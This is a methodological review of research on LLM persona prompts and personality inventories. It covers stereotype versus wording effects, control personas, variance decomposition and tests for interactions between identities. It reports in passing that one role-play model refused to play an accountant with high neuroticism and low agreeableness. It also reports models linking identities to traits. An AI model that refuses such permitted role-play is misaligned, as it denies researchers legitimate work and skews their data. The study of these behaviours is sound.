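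Those figures show that national stereotypes are usually, but not always, inaccurate. In the data from Terracciano's team, Poland's self-image matched both sets of measurements. A study of a single pair of countries could have picked one of the exceptions, and the only way to rule this out is to collect the stereotypes for that pair.

A more serious weakness is that the human differences all favored Americans. A stereotype that favored Americans on every trait would get every direction right, even if its correlation with the measured differences across the five traits were zero. A perfect match would occur by luck once in 32 times if the directions were five independent coin tosses, but half the time if one overall impression determined all five.

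The real differences are also less certain than the argument requires. The figures that GPT-4 matched came from a ten-item questionnaire, on which Americans scored 0.99 standard deviations higher in openness than South Koreans. Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017), in *Personality traits across countries*, gave a 120-item inventory to 130,602 people in 22 countries. In a table that Niszczota and colleagues compiled from these results, the gap is only 0.08 in openness and 0.04 in neuroticism, and the largest is 0.50, in agreeableness. That survey was online and in English, so its South Korean respondents may not have been typical. Still, a model could match the differences found in one survey but not those found in the other.

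Terracciano's team tested people's beliefs about their own culture, but the model might have copied outsiders' beliefs about Koreans, which are probably more common in English training text. Outsiders' beliefs do not seem to be more accurate, though. In earlier work that Terracciano and colleagues describe, raters who had lived in both the United States and the Philippines largely agreed on how the two peoples differ, but their judgments did not match the differences in self-reports.

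The supplement to the GPT-4 study proposes a better test, which is to check whether models are more accurate where stereotypes are more accurate. A model that copied stereotypes should do well on gender and badly on nationality, while one that had learned real tendencies should do reasonably well on both.

No study appears to have compared persona shifts with both stereotype ratings and measured group averages on a personality inventory. Niszczota's team and Choi and colleagues, who studied gender in hiring, had persona shifts and measured averages but no stereotype ratings. Much of the human data already exists. Terracciano's team published stereotype ratings for 49 cultures, and the NEO inventory and the 120-item inventory both measure 30 facets. A researcher would mainly need to run a facet-level inventory under matching personas, with control personas to measure the effect of wording.

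### Wrong directions and exaggerated gaps

Existing studies of models each cover part of the comparison and examine different faults. A model may get the direction of a group difference wrong, get the direction right but exaggerate the gap, or get the averages right but make the members of each group too much alike. A profile comparison that keeps the zero point detects wrong directions, and the gap in points detects exaggeration, but neither detects too little variation within a group.

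Cohen's d rises both when a model exaggerates the difference between groups and when its scores vary too little within them, as GPT-4's nationality gaps showed. For two groups of equal size, group membership explains d²/(d² + 4) of the variation in scores. In ratings by others, the gender difference in neuroticism is d = 0.43, so gender explains about 4% of the variation. If a model kept both averages the same but halved the spread within each gender, d would double to 0.86 and gender would explain 16%.

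Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025), in *From Anger to Joy*, tested the direction of national differences on a large scale, but for emotions rather than traits. They gave GPT-4o mini and three small open models 110 nationalities and asked what emotion the persona would feel in each of 7,665 real-life events. The events came from an international survey published in 1994, in which people from 16 countries described occasions when they had felt a given emotion. Averaged over three prompt templates, the models attributed shame more often to Asia-Pacific personas, and fear and joy more often to African ones. Their answers often differed from the emotions that the survey respondents reported, particularly for negative emotions such as anger, so the regional pattern is less likely to come from real tendencies. The team describes the pattern as stereotyped but did not collect ratings of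 what people believe about each nationality, so it may instead be an association peculiar to the models.

In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the Big Five traits of 1,000 Facebook users from their status updates. The users had also taken a 100-item IPIP questionnaire, and the models' ratings correlated with these self-reports at 0.27 (GPT-3.5) and 0.31 (GPT-4) on average. The table compares the gender differences in GPT-4's ratings with those in the users' own answers and with the stereotype that Löckenhoff's team measured. All figures are for women minus men, in standard deviations, and those for the Facebook users are approximate conversions from the published test statistics.

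| Trait | Stereotype in 26 nations | Users' self-reports | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.26 | 0.43 | Not significant |
| Extraversion | 0.06 | Not significant | 0.48 |
| Openness | 0.26 | Not significant | 0.18 |
| Agreeableness | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.28 | Not significant | 0.38 |

GPT-4's profile matches neither the stereotype nor the users' self-reports. It agrees with the stereotype on openness and conscientiousness, where the self-reports show no significant gender difference. But GPT-4's scores lack the gender gap in neuroticism that appears in both the stereotype and the self-reports, and they show a gap in extraversion that appears in neither. Women scored better on every trait except neuroticism. This looks more like a generally favorable impression of women than a belief about particular traits. GPT-3.5 produced the same pattern.

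These ratings are not persona shifts, however, because the prompt never stated the user's gender. Women may have written friendlier posts than men, in which case the model was responding to a real difference in the text, even if that difference is a poor guide to personality. Attaching different gender labels to the same posts would separate the effect of the label from that of the writing. Peters and Matz suggest giving models demographic information in future work, but warn that doing so could amplify the models' biases.

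Reversing the persona prompt is another way to look for associations between groups and traits. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models sets of answers to the abbreviated Eysenck questionnaire and asked them to describe the person behind each set, including gender, sexual orientation, politics and religion. The 826 sets came from students that GPT-4o had simulated in the earlier study by Ferreira and colleagues. The team then changed the answers to give every respondent the highest possible psychoticism score, kept the other scales unchanged and asked again. The table gives the average share of personas with each attribute.

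| Model | LGBTQ+, original answers | LGBTQ+, maximum psychoticism | Progressive, original answers | Progressive, maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 94% | 35% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 99% | 9% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 3% | 37% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 16% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 65% | 99% |

In GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearly all of the increase came from non-binary personas, who made up 89% and 97% of the personas with the maximum psychoticism score. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links high psychoticism to LGBTQ+ identity. Because the scale is associated with aggression and antisocial behavior, they worry that the models treat these identities as pathological.

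The psychoticism scale also covers ignoring rules and conventions, so a possible milder reading is that the models associated being non-binary with being unconventional. This would fit the rise in progressive politics in all five models and the rise in atheism from 2% to 80% in Llama 3.1 70B. It would still be a different stereotype. Changing the answers one at a time would show which ones the models were reacting to.

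The team also maximized neuroticism. The share of women rose from 88% to 98% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 22% to 30% in Llama 3.1 70B, and hardly changed in GPT-3.5. Women are stereotyped as more neurotic and also score higher on measures of neuroticism, so the increases could reflect either the stereotype or the real difference. The result for psychoticism is more informative because no known group difference could explain it.

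But inferring a group from a trait differs from inferring a trait from a group. Most professional basketball players are tall, but few tall people are professional basketball players. A model that describes a rule-breaker as non-binary might still give a non-binary persona an ordinary psychoticism score. The prompt also required one description per set of answers, and a model that tends to choose the most likely option can give nearly unanimous answers even when the association is modest. The 99% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore shows that the association exists but is little evidence of how strong it is, and persona shifts for the same groups could be small.

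### Too little variety within a group

A portrayal can be stereotyped even when each detail is plausible. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes a study presented at an AI conference in January 2026. The researchers asked more than 1,500 personas in models including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 to describe themselves, and asked 141 real people the same questions. A chatbot playing a 50-year-old African American woman talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real person might mention one or two of these, but people generally talked about more individual matters such as work, parenting, volunteering and health.

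The stereotype here comes mostly from combining the topics. If 30% of real women in this group mentioned each of the four topics, and the topics were independent, fewer than 1% would mention all four. A model that mentioned all four every time would present a rare answer as typical. The study used free text rather than an inventory, but the same could happen with questionnaire items, and an average trait score would not reveal it.

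*The Chameleon's Limit* measured this kind of sameness with the 44-item Big Five Inventory. It gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, gender, country, occupation and hobbies, and compared their answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States. One measure, coverage, treats each set of 44 answers as a point and calculates the share of real people who have a persona at least as close to them as their nearest human neighbors are.

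Coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80, so even with the best model, a fifth of the people resembled no persona. A second measure estimates in how many independent ways answers vary among similar respondents. It was 14.4 for people and between 4.6 and 7.3 for seven of the eight models. The eighth, MiniMax-M2-Her, reached 22.3 but had the lowest coverage, so its personas varied widely but resembled few real respondents. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, chose the neutral option for 84% of its answers. Adding personas barely improved coverage in any model.

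The study's design may explain part of this pattern. Each persona's description stated its Big Five traits as low, neutral or high, so a model that followed these labels would sort its personas into clusters. The models that followed them most closely produced such clusters, with d above 6 between personas labeled high and low on a trait. These are effects of trait descriptors, not identity descriptors. None of the eight models is from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

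Similar answers within a group need not come from stereotypes. If a model answers similarly for every persona, women will resemble men as much as they resemble each other. To check for this, the study calculated how much of the variation in answers to 131 moral dilemmas came from each persona's stated politics. It was at most 0.5% in any model, so the answers hardly depended on politics. The same calculation for gender or nationality on a personality inventory would show whether a lack of variety reflects stereotypes of particular groups or a single default personality.

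Some stereotyping doesn't show up in the scores because it leads a model to refuse the persona. One of the role-play models, HER-32B, refused to play an accountant with high neuroticism and low agreeableness, partly on the grounds that such a personality was a poor fit for a stable accounting career. The researchers had deliberately kept such unusual but realistic combinations. If a model refuses them, the completed questionnaires will describe a population that fits the stereotype better than the one requested.

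## Experiments that separate identity from wording

Human data can show what a persona shift resembles, but not whether the shift would persist if the prompt were reworded. To test that, a researcher has to vary the identity and the wording in the same experiment. A study that collects thousands of answers with one template measures the difference between two identities very precisely for that wording, but provides no information about other wordings.

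### Crossing identities with templates

The basic design has four steps:

1. Choose the identities to compare, such as "a woman" and "a man".
2. Write several templates, such as "You are …", "Answer as … would" and "Imagine that you are …".
3. Insert every identity into every template.
4. Give the model the inventory several times with each resulting prompt, and calculate a trait score for each run.

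The templates should differ only in wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires prompt variants to share the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. Lettered options and a bare numerical scale therefore don't belong in the same set of templates, since changing the format may change what the score measures. Researchers interested in format can vary it separately. Schelb and colleagues' software automates much of this work by running every combination of model, persona and random seed from one configuration file.

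Each score is then the sum of five parts:

score = mean + identity + template + identity-by-template + noise

The invented neuroticism scores below show what the parts mean. Each score is an average over many runs, so it has almost no noise.

| Template | "A woman" | "A man" | Difference | Template average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.90 | 2.50 | +0.40 | 2.70 |
| B | 2.60 | 2.30 | +0.30 | 2.45 |
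| C | 3.10 | 3.20 | −0.10 | 3.15 |
| D | 2.40 | 2.20 | +0.20 | 2.30 |
| Average | 2.75 | 2.55 | +0.20 | 2.65 |

The mean is 2.65. The identity term is an identity's average minus this mean, which gives +0.10 for the woman and −0.10 for the man. If the model has encoded a stereotype, this term should differ clearly from zero.

The template term is how much a template shifts scores for every identity. Template C raises scores by 0.50, and template D lowers them by 0.35. This part of prompt sensitivity cancels out in a comparison of the two identities under the same template.

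The identity-by-template term, or interaction, is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain. Without it, the woman's score under template C would be 2.65 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 3.25. The actual score is 3.10, so the interaction is −0.15. This part of prompt sensitivity can be mistaken for a stereotype. If "woman" changes the scores only because it changes the prompt's wording, its effect should depend on the words around it. Most of the difference between the identities would then come from the interaction, and the identity term would be close to zero.

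Noise is the variation between runs with an identical prompt. It has no bearing on either explanation, and more runs reduce it.

The identity term does not measure stereotyping alone, because the word "woman" appears in all four templates and a model could react to the word itself, largely independently of how it represents women. Changing the descriptor as well as the template helps check for this. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, found that Gemma 7B refused 28.7% of prompts when given the persona of a "black person" but only 3.0% when given that of an "african-american person". As they point out, the two terms don't cover exactly the same people, but the groups overlap so much that a belief about the group can't easily explain the gap.

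### Estimating the size of each part

The variation between runs of the same prompt gives the noise variance. To estimate the interaction, the researcher subtracts the mean, identity and template effects from each cell of the table. In the example, the residuals are ±0.10, ±0.05, ±0.15 and 0. Their squares sum to 0.07, and dividing by 3 degrees of freedom gives a variance of 0.023, or a standard deviation of 0.15. With few runs per cell, part of that variance is noise, so the researcher subtracts the noise variance divided by the number of runs per cell.

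The four template averages have a variance of 0.138. Subtracting half of the interaction variance, because each average covers two identities, leaves 0.127, which is a standard deviation of 0.36. In this example, the choice of template changes scores more than the identity does, but most of that change is the same for the woman and the man.

When a study has more identities or missing answers, researchers normally use a mixed model, which estimates all the variances together. It treats some factors as fixed, meaning only the chosen examples matter, and others as random, meaning the examples stand for a larger population. Messing treats prompt wordings as random and the language model and temperature as fixed. In a persona study, identities would normally be fixed too, because the question is about women and men, not a random sample of possible groups. If prompts name two identities at once,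 researchers also need to compare all four label combinations.

### Why four templates are too few

The four differences in the table average 0.20, and three of them are positive. To test whether the difference would hold for other wordings, the researcher treats each template's difference as a single observation:

standard deviation = √((0.20² + 0.10² + 0.30² + 0²) / 3) = 0.216

standard error = 0.216 / √4 = 0.108

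t = 0.20 / 0.108 = 1.85

With 3 degrees of freedom, t must exceed 3.18 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is 0.16 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to +0.54, so the result does not generalize beyond these four wordings.

Collecting more answers with the same templates would not help. Suppose each combination had 1,000 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs. The standard error of the difference under any one template would be 0.013. A researcher using only template C would find that men scored higher on neuroticism, with a t of about 7.5, and one using only template A would find the opposite with even more confidence. Pooling all 8,000 runs as if they were independent gives a t of about 20, compared with the 1.85 calculated above from the same data.

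Psychologists have known about this error since 1973, when Herbert Clark called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) explains that researchers who treat particular words or sentences as fixed risk making general claims that hold only for the language they sampled. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to base sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, and not on the number of answers.

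More templates would help. The table shows what would happen if the average difference and its spread stayed the same.

| Templates | Standard error | t | t needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.108 | 1.85 | 3.18 |
| 6 | 0.088 | 2.27 | 2.57 |
| 7 | 0.082 | 2.449 | 2.447 |
| 8 | 0.076 | 2.62 | 2.36 |
| 12 | 0.062 | 3.21 | 2.20 |

Seven templates would be just enough to settle the question, and eight would leave a small margin. Adding templates lowers the standard error. It also lowers the required t value, because the spread is estimated more precisely.

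But new templates won't reproduce the old average and spread exactly. If the true average were 0.20 and the true spread 0.216, an experiment with eight templates would reach significance only about 60% of the time. An 80% chance would require about a dozen templates.

Four templates also give a poor estimate of the spread. The 95% interval around 0.216 runs from 0.12 to 0.81 with four templates, and from 0.14 to 0.44 with eight. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, makes the same point about estimates from four prompts and recommends six to ten vetted paraphrases. It adds that lowering the temperature makes repeated runs more consistent but does not reduce differences between prompts.

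A harder problem is that no list of all possible templates exists. The statistics assume the templates were drawn at random, but in practice a researcher wrote them or generated paraphrases with a model. Eight near-copies of one sentence would produce a small spread and a misleadingly narrow interval. One alternative is to treat the four wordings as fixed and claim only that the average difference under those wordings is 0.20. With 1,000 runs per combination, that claim would be very secure.

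### Spending runs on templates

Messing's formula for the uncertainty of an average has a term for each source of variation, divided by the number of times the design samples it. For the difference between two identities, it reduces to:

variance of the average difference = (variance between templates) / T + 2 × (noise variance) / (T × R)

where T is the number of templates and R the number of runs per combination. Adding runs shrinks only the last term, while adding templates shrinks both.

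With a spread of 0.216 between templates and 0.3 between runs, 80 questionnaires per identity give a standard error of 0.12 if they cover four templates, and 0.07 if they cover twenty. With four templates, even 8,000 questionnaires per identity would only reduce it to 0.11.

Messing found a similar pattern in a safety benchmark where language models judged other models' answers. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. In this benchmark and in an application on political ideology, standard errors that ignored these sources of variation were 53% to 70% too small.

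In the benchmark, prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, but the interaction between prompt and judge accounted for 12.4%. The wording changed how the judges differed while hardly changing the average rating. A template in a persona study could likewise alter the gap between two groups without changing the average score, so a researcher has to measure the interaction separately.

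Published breakdowns of variance for personas often leave this term out. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports that personas explained 92.3% of the variance in self-reported ADHD symptoms, and prompt wording only 0.5%. But those personas were trait descriptors that stated how strong the symptoms were, so the result mostly shows that the models followed instructions. *Measure what Matters* (2025) tested what models would do in described situations. The situation explained 38.9% of the variance and the persona 3.75%, while 57.3% remained unexplained. The paper cautions that this remainder may include interactions between persona and situation as well as noise.

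*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates the effect of wording from random noise. It asks each question with one prompt and ten random seeds, then with 30 prompt variants at temperature 0, and compares the two standard deviations. This shows how sensitive a model's answer is to wording, but a researcher would have to repeat the comparison for each identity to learn whether the gap between identities also depends on wording.

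Researchers can also get the result they hope for through their choice of template. Messing cites a re-evaluation by Baumann and colleagues in which changing the model or the prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects. In the invented example, choosing template A would double the average difference, and template C would reverse it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* calls for researchers to disclose the prompts they tried and abandoned, and to decide in advance how to correct for the number of comparisons.

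### Choosing a control

Crossing identities with templates tests whether a difference between two identities is stable across templates. Controls show how much of a shift in scores comes from adding any persona, or any text at all. Four types of control are common, and each removes a different part of the effect.

The simplest control, which Taday Morocho and colleagues used, is the same prompt with no persona. The difference in scores between the two prompts includes the effect of asking the model to be a person at all, as in the agreeableness example near the start.

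A neutral persona, such as "a person", removes that general effect. Luz de Araujo and Roth used "a helpful assistant" as the neutral role and worded it 30 ways, so they could also measure prompt sensitivity. They compared it with 162 other personas, including genders, nationalities, occupations and political figures, in seven models from 2023 and 2024. The models answered questionnaires on seven attitudes, such as altruism, empathy and traditionalism, but did not take a Big Five inventory.

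Answers varied more across the 162 personas than across the 30 paraphrases of the same role, for every attitude in every model. But the paraphrases still changed the answers significantly in 35 of the 49 combinations of model and attitude, compared with 44 for the other personas. The size of the variation therefore distinguished identities from paraphrases much better than a significance test would have.

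Even that comparison is weak evidence about any particular identity. The personas included fascists and dictators, and personas that extreme should differ more than paraphrases do. "A woman" and "a man" may still differ no more than two versions of "a helpful assistant". A stricter test would compare the variation within each category of persona with the variation among the paraphrases. The team did this for refusals, and in GPT-4 only four of the twelve categories varied more than the paraphrases.

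A persona with an irrelevant attribute, such as a favorite color, keeps the form of a persona prompt without the relevant content. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models names or favorite colors, with sentences such as "Your favorite color is green", before testing them on 27 knowledge and reasoning tasks. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points, though these attributes should not have affected it. That figure is for the worst persona in each set, so a typical name or color lowered accuracy less. The study also measured accuracy, not personality. Names are poor controls in a study of identity, because a name like "Fatima" suggests a gender and a culture.

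Replacing a persona prompt with other text of the same length controls for the amount of text and its position. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) simulated investors by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a written investment mandate. The mandate appeared only at the start in one condition and again at every step in another. In the placebo condition, a regulatory notice of the same length took the mandate's place at every step. The estimated probability of the intended persona was 66.5% with the mandate only at the start, 62.7% with the placebo and 87.3% with the repeated mandate. The higher probability evidently came from the content of the repeated text, not its length.

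In the same experiment, repeating the mandate moved the investors' behavior in opposite directions for different personas, so when the study pooled the personas, the repeated mandate and the placebo did not differ significantly (p = 0.72). Averaging would also hide identity effects if scores rose for one group and fell for another.

Removing a personality description without replacing it with text of the same length changes both the content and the length of the prompt. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) removed the personality description from simulated people seeking help and kept their demographic details identical. This controls well for demographic content, but it shortened the prompt from 6,243 to 1,723 characters. Filler text as long as the removed description would have kept the length the same.

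### Is the placebo inert?

Degli Esposti (2026), in *Calibrating the Instrument*, tested a placebo against messages with a known tone. A DeepSeek model played 120 residents of a fictional Italian town. Each resident had a background story that implied a low, medium or high level of trust in the local council. The model rated that trust from 1 to 10 before and after receiving a council notice about the water supply, a placebo notice about a neighborhood festival, or no notice.

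The festival notice changed trust by −0.025, +0.042 and −0.058 points at three temperature settings, compared with no message. The notice with bad news about the water lowered trust by about 1.65 points. The model therefore reacted to the content of the notice rather than to receiving one. The experiment tested messages and measured trust, so it does not show that an irrelevant persona would leave personality scores unchanged.

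To test whether the placebo was inert, Degli Esposti set a band of ±0.5 points in advance and treated any average difference inside it as negligible. This is the right kind of test, because a non-significant difference may only mean that the sample was small. But the band has to suit the effects under study. The notice with good news raised trust by only 0.20 to 0.35 points relative to no message, so it would have counted as negligible too. Half a point is 5.6% of the scale, which is more than the average effect of the nationality label on GPT-4's personality scores. A persona study would need a band of perhaps 1% or 2%, and enough templates to show that the whole confidence interval lies inside it.

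A control that has no effect on one outcome may affect another. At the lowest temperature, the festival notice raised the council's credibility by 0.23 points, while ratings with no message fell by 0.03. Designers also can't always predict a text's effect. Degli Esposti wrote one notice to be mildly positive, but it lowered trust by about half a point, apparently because it promised nothing definite. A pilot test of "neutral" personas would catch such mistakes.

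### Does any disclosure have the same effect?

A control can also keep the sentence the same and change only the group it names. *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added one sentence, such as "I'm Black" or "I'm an immigrant", before otherwise unchanged social media posts by people in distress. Nine versions named a marginalized identity, four named a majority identity, two controls read "I'm a student" and "I'm a teacher", and one version had no added sentence. Six models replied to each post, and the team recorded how often a reply presented the writer's identity as a cause of the distress when the post did not.

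The table shows the percentage of replies that did so for 654 posts expressing suicidal thoughts, when the prompt was a plain instruction to be helpful and empathetic.

| Added sentence | Gemini-3.8-Flash | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalized identity (average of nine) | 4.6% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Immigrant | 14.4% | 10.7% | 1.4% |
| Muslim | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Majority identity (average of four) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
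| Student or teacher | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| None | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

In Gemini and Qwen, adding a sentence about oneself did not produce the effect by itself, since the rates for the student and teacher versions were no higher than the rate with no sentence. The effect also varied widely between marginalized groups, which a general reaction to personal disclosure would not explain. The rates were above zero even with no disclosure, probably because the language model that judged the replies made errors, so differences of about a point mean little.

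This is good evidence that the content of the identity mattered. However, the identity was the user's, not a persona's, and the outcome was a free-text explanation, not a personality score. The study also used only one sentence pattern, so it can't show whether "I moved here from another country" would have had the same effect as "I'm an immigrant".

### When the irrelevant attribute is not irrelevant

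Researchers who use control personas assume that an attribute such as a favorite color has no bearing on the trait. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can easily fail. They changed a persona's attitude to risk and asked which of two otherwise equivalent phone cases the person would choose, one vivid orange and the other muted gray. In all eight commercial and five open models they tested on such questions, changing one attribute also changed choices it should not have affected.

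The main experiment compared three versions of the prompt in open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. One left the color preference unstated, another stated a clear preference, and the third stated that the person had none. For each question, the team measured how much the probability of choosing an option changed when they reversed the attitude to risk, and counted changes of more than 15 percentage points.

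Depending on the model, between 0% and 3.6% of 477 test cases passed that threshold with a stated preference, compared with 37.7% to 76.3% with an explicit statement of no preference. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. The 477 cases reuse only 40 question texts, so they are not 477 independent tests, but the gap also appeared on 160 newly written questions, where 51% to 81% passed with stated neutrality and almost none did with a stated preference.

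In 1,240 cases, a model's choice shifted substantially both when the prompt stated neutrality and when it left the preference unstated. The two shifts were in the same direction in 1,237 of those cases, so they were not random reactions to wording. The models seem to have learned to associate taking risks with liking vivid colors. A control persona with a favorite color could therefore change a personality score through a learned association, and a researcher who assumed the color was irrelevant would wrongly attribute the change to prompt sensitivity. Using several unrelated control attributes makes this mistake less likely.

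The association can also distort the effect that researchers are trying to measure. In simulated investment choices, a risk-seeking persona chose the more volatile fund 95.0 percentage points more often than a cautious persona did when that fund's brochure had a vivid color. When the colors were swapped, the difference was 69.5 points. The prompt stated that the colors were random and that the person had no color preference. The 25.5-point gap is an average over five models, two of which showed little or no gap.

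Stating that an attribute is neutral is therefore a weak way to hold it constant. Telling a model that a woman and a man have no particular interests may not stop it from giving them different ones. A specific statement, such as giving both the same occupation, should work better, but it narrows the question to people in that occupation. Ren and colleagues tried to fix the problem in the open models by blocking the connections that let them read the risk description while comparing the options. This cut the unwanted shifts by 72% to 88%, but complete blocking also removed nearly all of the intended effect on questions about risk.

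This study used personas that described preferences rather than social groups, and it measured choices rather than personality scores. A study of identity and personality could therefore use the methods of all three control experiments, but these experiments do not estimate the size of the identity effect.

### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what each source of a persona shift predicts if it acts alone. "Gap" means the difference between two identities.

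| Test | Encoded stereotype | Prompt sensitivity | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the template | The gap keeps its direction | The gap varies and may change direction | The gap keeps its direction if the identity changes agreement in the same way each time |
| Add a control persona | It moves the trait less than the identity does | It moves the trait about as far as the identity does | It moves the score only if it changes agreement |
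| Separate the raw answers by key | Forward- and reverse-keyed answers move in opposite directions | No fixed pattern | Both move in the same direction |
| Repeat in other models | Models trained on similar text tend to agree on the direction | Models have no reason to agree | Models may differ, since some lean toward agreeing and others toward disagreeing |

Results will often be mixed. If the gap keeps its direction under every template but varies in size, the model has probably learned an association that some wordings bring out more strongly. For example, when Goel and colleagues replaced the plain instruction with clinical guidelines, Gemini's rate fell from 4.6% to 0.1% for marginalized identities and from 0.5% to zero for majority identities. This large interaction shows that instructions can suppress the association, but it doesn't show that the original wording created it. An interaction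 is the strongest evidence against a stereotype when the gap changes direction between templates.

Sometimes only the forward-keyed answers move. In the trait-and-bias equation, this happens when the trait and the tendency to agree change by the same amount. For example, if forward-keyed answers rise by 0.4 and reverse-keyed answers don't change, the trait and the tendency to agree each rose by 0.2.

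A gap may also persist across every paraphrase in one model and be absent from another. The gender difference in emotionality, for example, was very large in Claude Opus 4.5 and almost zero in HyperCLOVA X. The models may have learned different associations, or later training may have suppressed the association in one of them. Disagreement between models therefore rules out a stereotype that all of them apply, but not one that only some of them apply. Agreement doesn't establish a stereotype, because models that share training text can also share an arbitrary association. If a gap is stable and larger than those from several controls, comparing it with human beliefs and measured group differences can help show whether it is a social stereotype or an arbitrary association.

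The answer may also differ between traits in the same model. GPT-4's score gaps between nationalities were stable across questionnaire languages for extraversion but not for agreeableness.

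## Personas that combine several identities

A persona prompt can name several groups at once, such as "a poor Dalit woman" (Dalits belong to castes that Hindu society long treated as untouchable). If a model has stereotypes of Dalits and of women, it may simply apply both. The labels may also interact, meaning that the model responds to the combination in a way that can't be predicted from either label alone. In November 2026, Rahul and colleagues looked for such interactions with a set of questionnaires that included a Big Five inventory, then repeated the test with reworded prompts. Their results therefore bear on whether identity effects persist when the wording changes.

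### The invented Indians and their questionnaires

Each of the 10,000 personas has a gender identity, an age, a sexual orientation, a socioeconomic status, a religion and a caste or community. The team assigned these independently, except that it chose a religion to fit the caste. These traits are correlated in real populations, but assigning them independently makes it possible to estimate each label's effect.

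Each prompt places the persona in an everyday scene, for example among people waiting for a ferry or queuing at a government office. A separate sentence reveals each of the persona's six attributes, starting with gender and continuing with the other five in random order. The team wrote 50 scene templates and assigned them at random. For the Big Five items, it used only the 30 that describe just the setting, because a detail such as a well-stocked study could hint at a trait.

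Thirteen open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, none above 24 billion parameters, rated each persona on 82 third-person items, one per prompt, at a temperature of 0. Fifty items came from the IPIP inventory described earlier, and the rest measured need for cognition (roughly, enjoyment of thinking), empathic concern, anxiety and depression. The team also queried DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through its API and reported its results separately. That model has 552 billion parameters, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*.

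### What two labels predict

Think of a persona's scores as a point with one coordinate per trait. Each label moves the point some distance in some direction. If two labels don't interact, the combination should be at

average profile + shift for the first label + shift for the second label

This is the additive prediction, and the distance between it and the model's actual scores measures the interaction.

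In the paper's example, one label moves the scores by 3 points and the other moves them by 4 points at a right angle to the first, as when the labels affect different traits. The persona with both labels is then √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the average. Its scores are exactly what adding the two shifts gives, so there is no interaction.

Many audits would nevertheless report one, because they compare the combination's distance from the average with that of each label alone, and 5 is more than 4. Writing θ for the angle between the two shifts, the squared distance of the combination exceeds that of the larger shift by

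3² + 2 × 3 × 4 × cos θ = 9 + 24 cos θ

This is positive for any angle below about 112 degrees, so the usual criterion would flag these two labels even if they pushed the scores in partly opposite directions.

The same criterion can miss a real interaction. Suppose a model ignores the 3-point label whenever the 4-point label is present. The combination's score is then 3 points from the additive prediction, but it does not meet the criterion because it is 4 points from the average, no further than the 4-point label alone.

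### A test that keeps each label's own effect

Most combinations will differ slightly from their prediction by chance alone. To find out how much, Rahul and colleagues fitted a regression with all six attributes, which splits each persona's answers into a part explained by the labels and a remainder. For each persona, they randomly kept or flipped the sign of the remainder, then added it back to the explained part.

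The resulting data keep each label's own effect but not the interactions. An interaction shifts the remainders of everyone with that combination in the same direction, and the random flips cancel that shift. The team repeated this 2,000 times, refitting the regression each time. The team flagged a real combination only if its departure, adjusted for group size, exceeded the largest departure in 95% of the artificial datasets. This rule is meant to keep the chance of any false flag in the whole audit at 5%.

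The usual null test uses shuffling to remove every effect of identity, including the separate effect of each label. Almost any combination whose labels affect scores can therefore produce a significant result.

The team compared the tests on synthetic data built from three models' real answers, keeping the label effects but removing the interactions. They then added interactions of known size to see which tests detected them.

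| Test | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|
| Usual criterion, usual null | 66.1 | 48% |
| Usual criterion, new null | 0.03 | 32% |
| Distance from the additive prediction, new null | 0.09 | 84% |

The new null removes the false flags, but only the new distance measure also finds most of the planted interactions. The 84% detection rate is somewhat inflated because the planted pattern copied combinations that the new test had already picked out in real answers. The new test is also weaker when the whole interaction is in a single item. It found 53% of those planted cases, while a separate regression for each item found 97%, although nearly half of the regressions' flags were false.

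### Which combinations interact

The team tested 738 pairs of labels, each shared by at least 50 personas. Per open model, the test flagged an average of 22 pairs (3.0%) on trait and symptom scores and 55 (7.5%) on the separate items. The usual criterion flagged 52 pairs on the scale scores, only about nine of which were among the 22. For most pairs, the team found no sign that the combination differs from the sum of its labels' separate effects, though the test could easily miss a small interaction.

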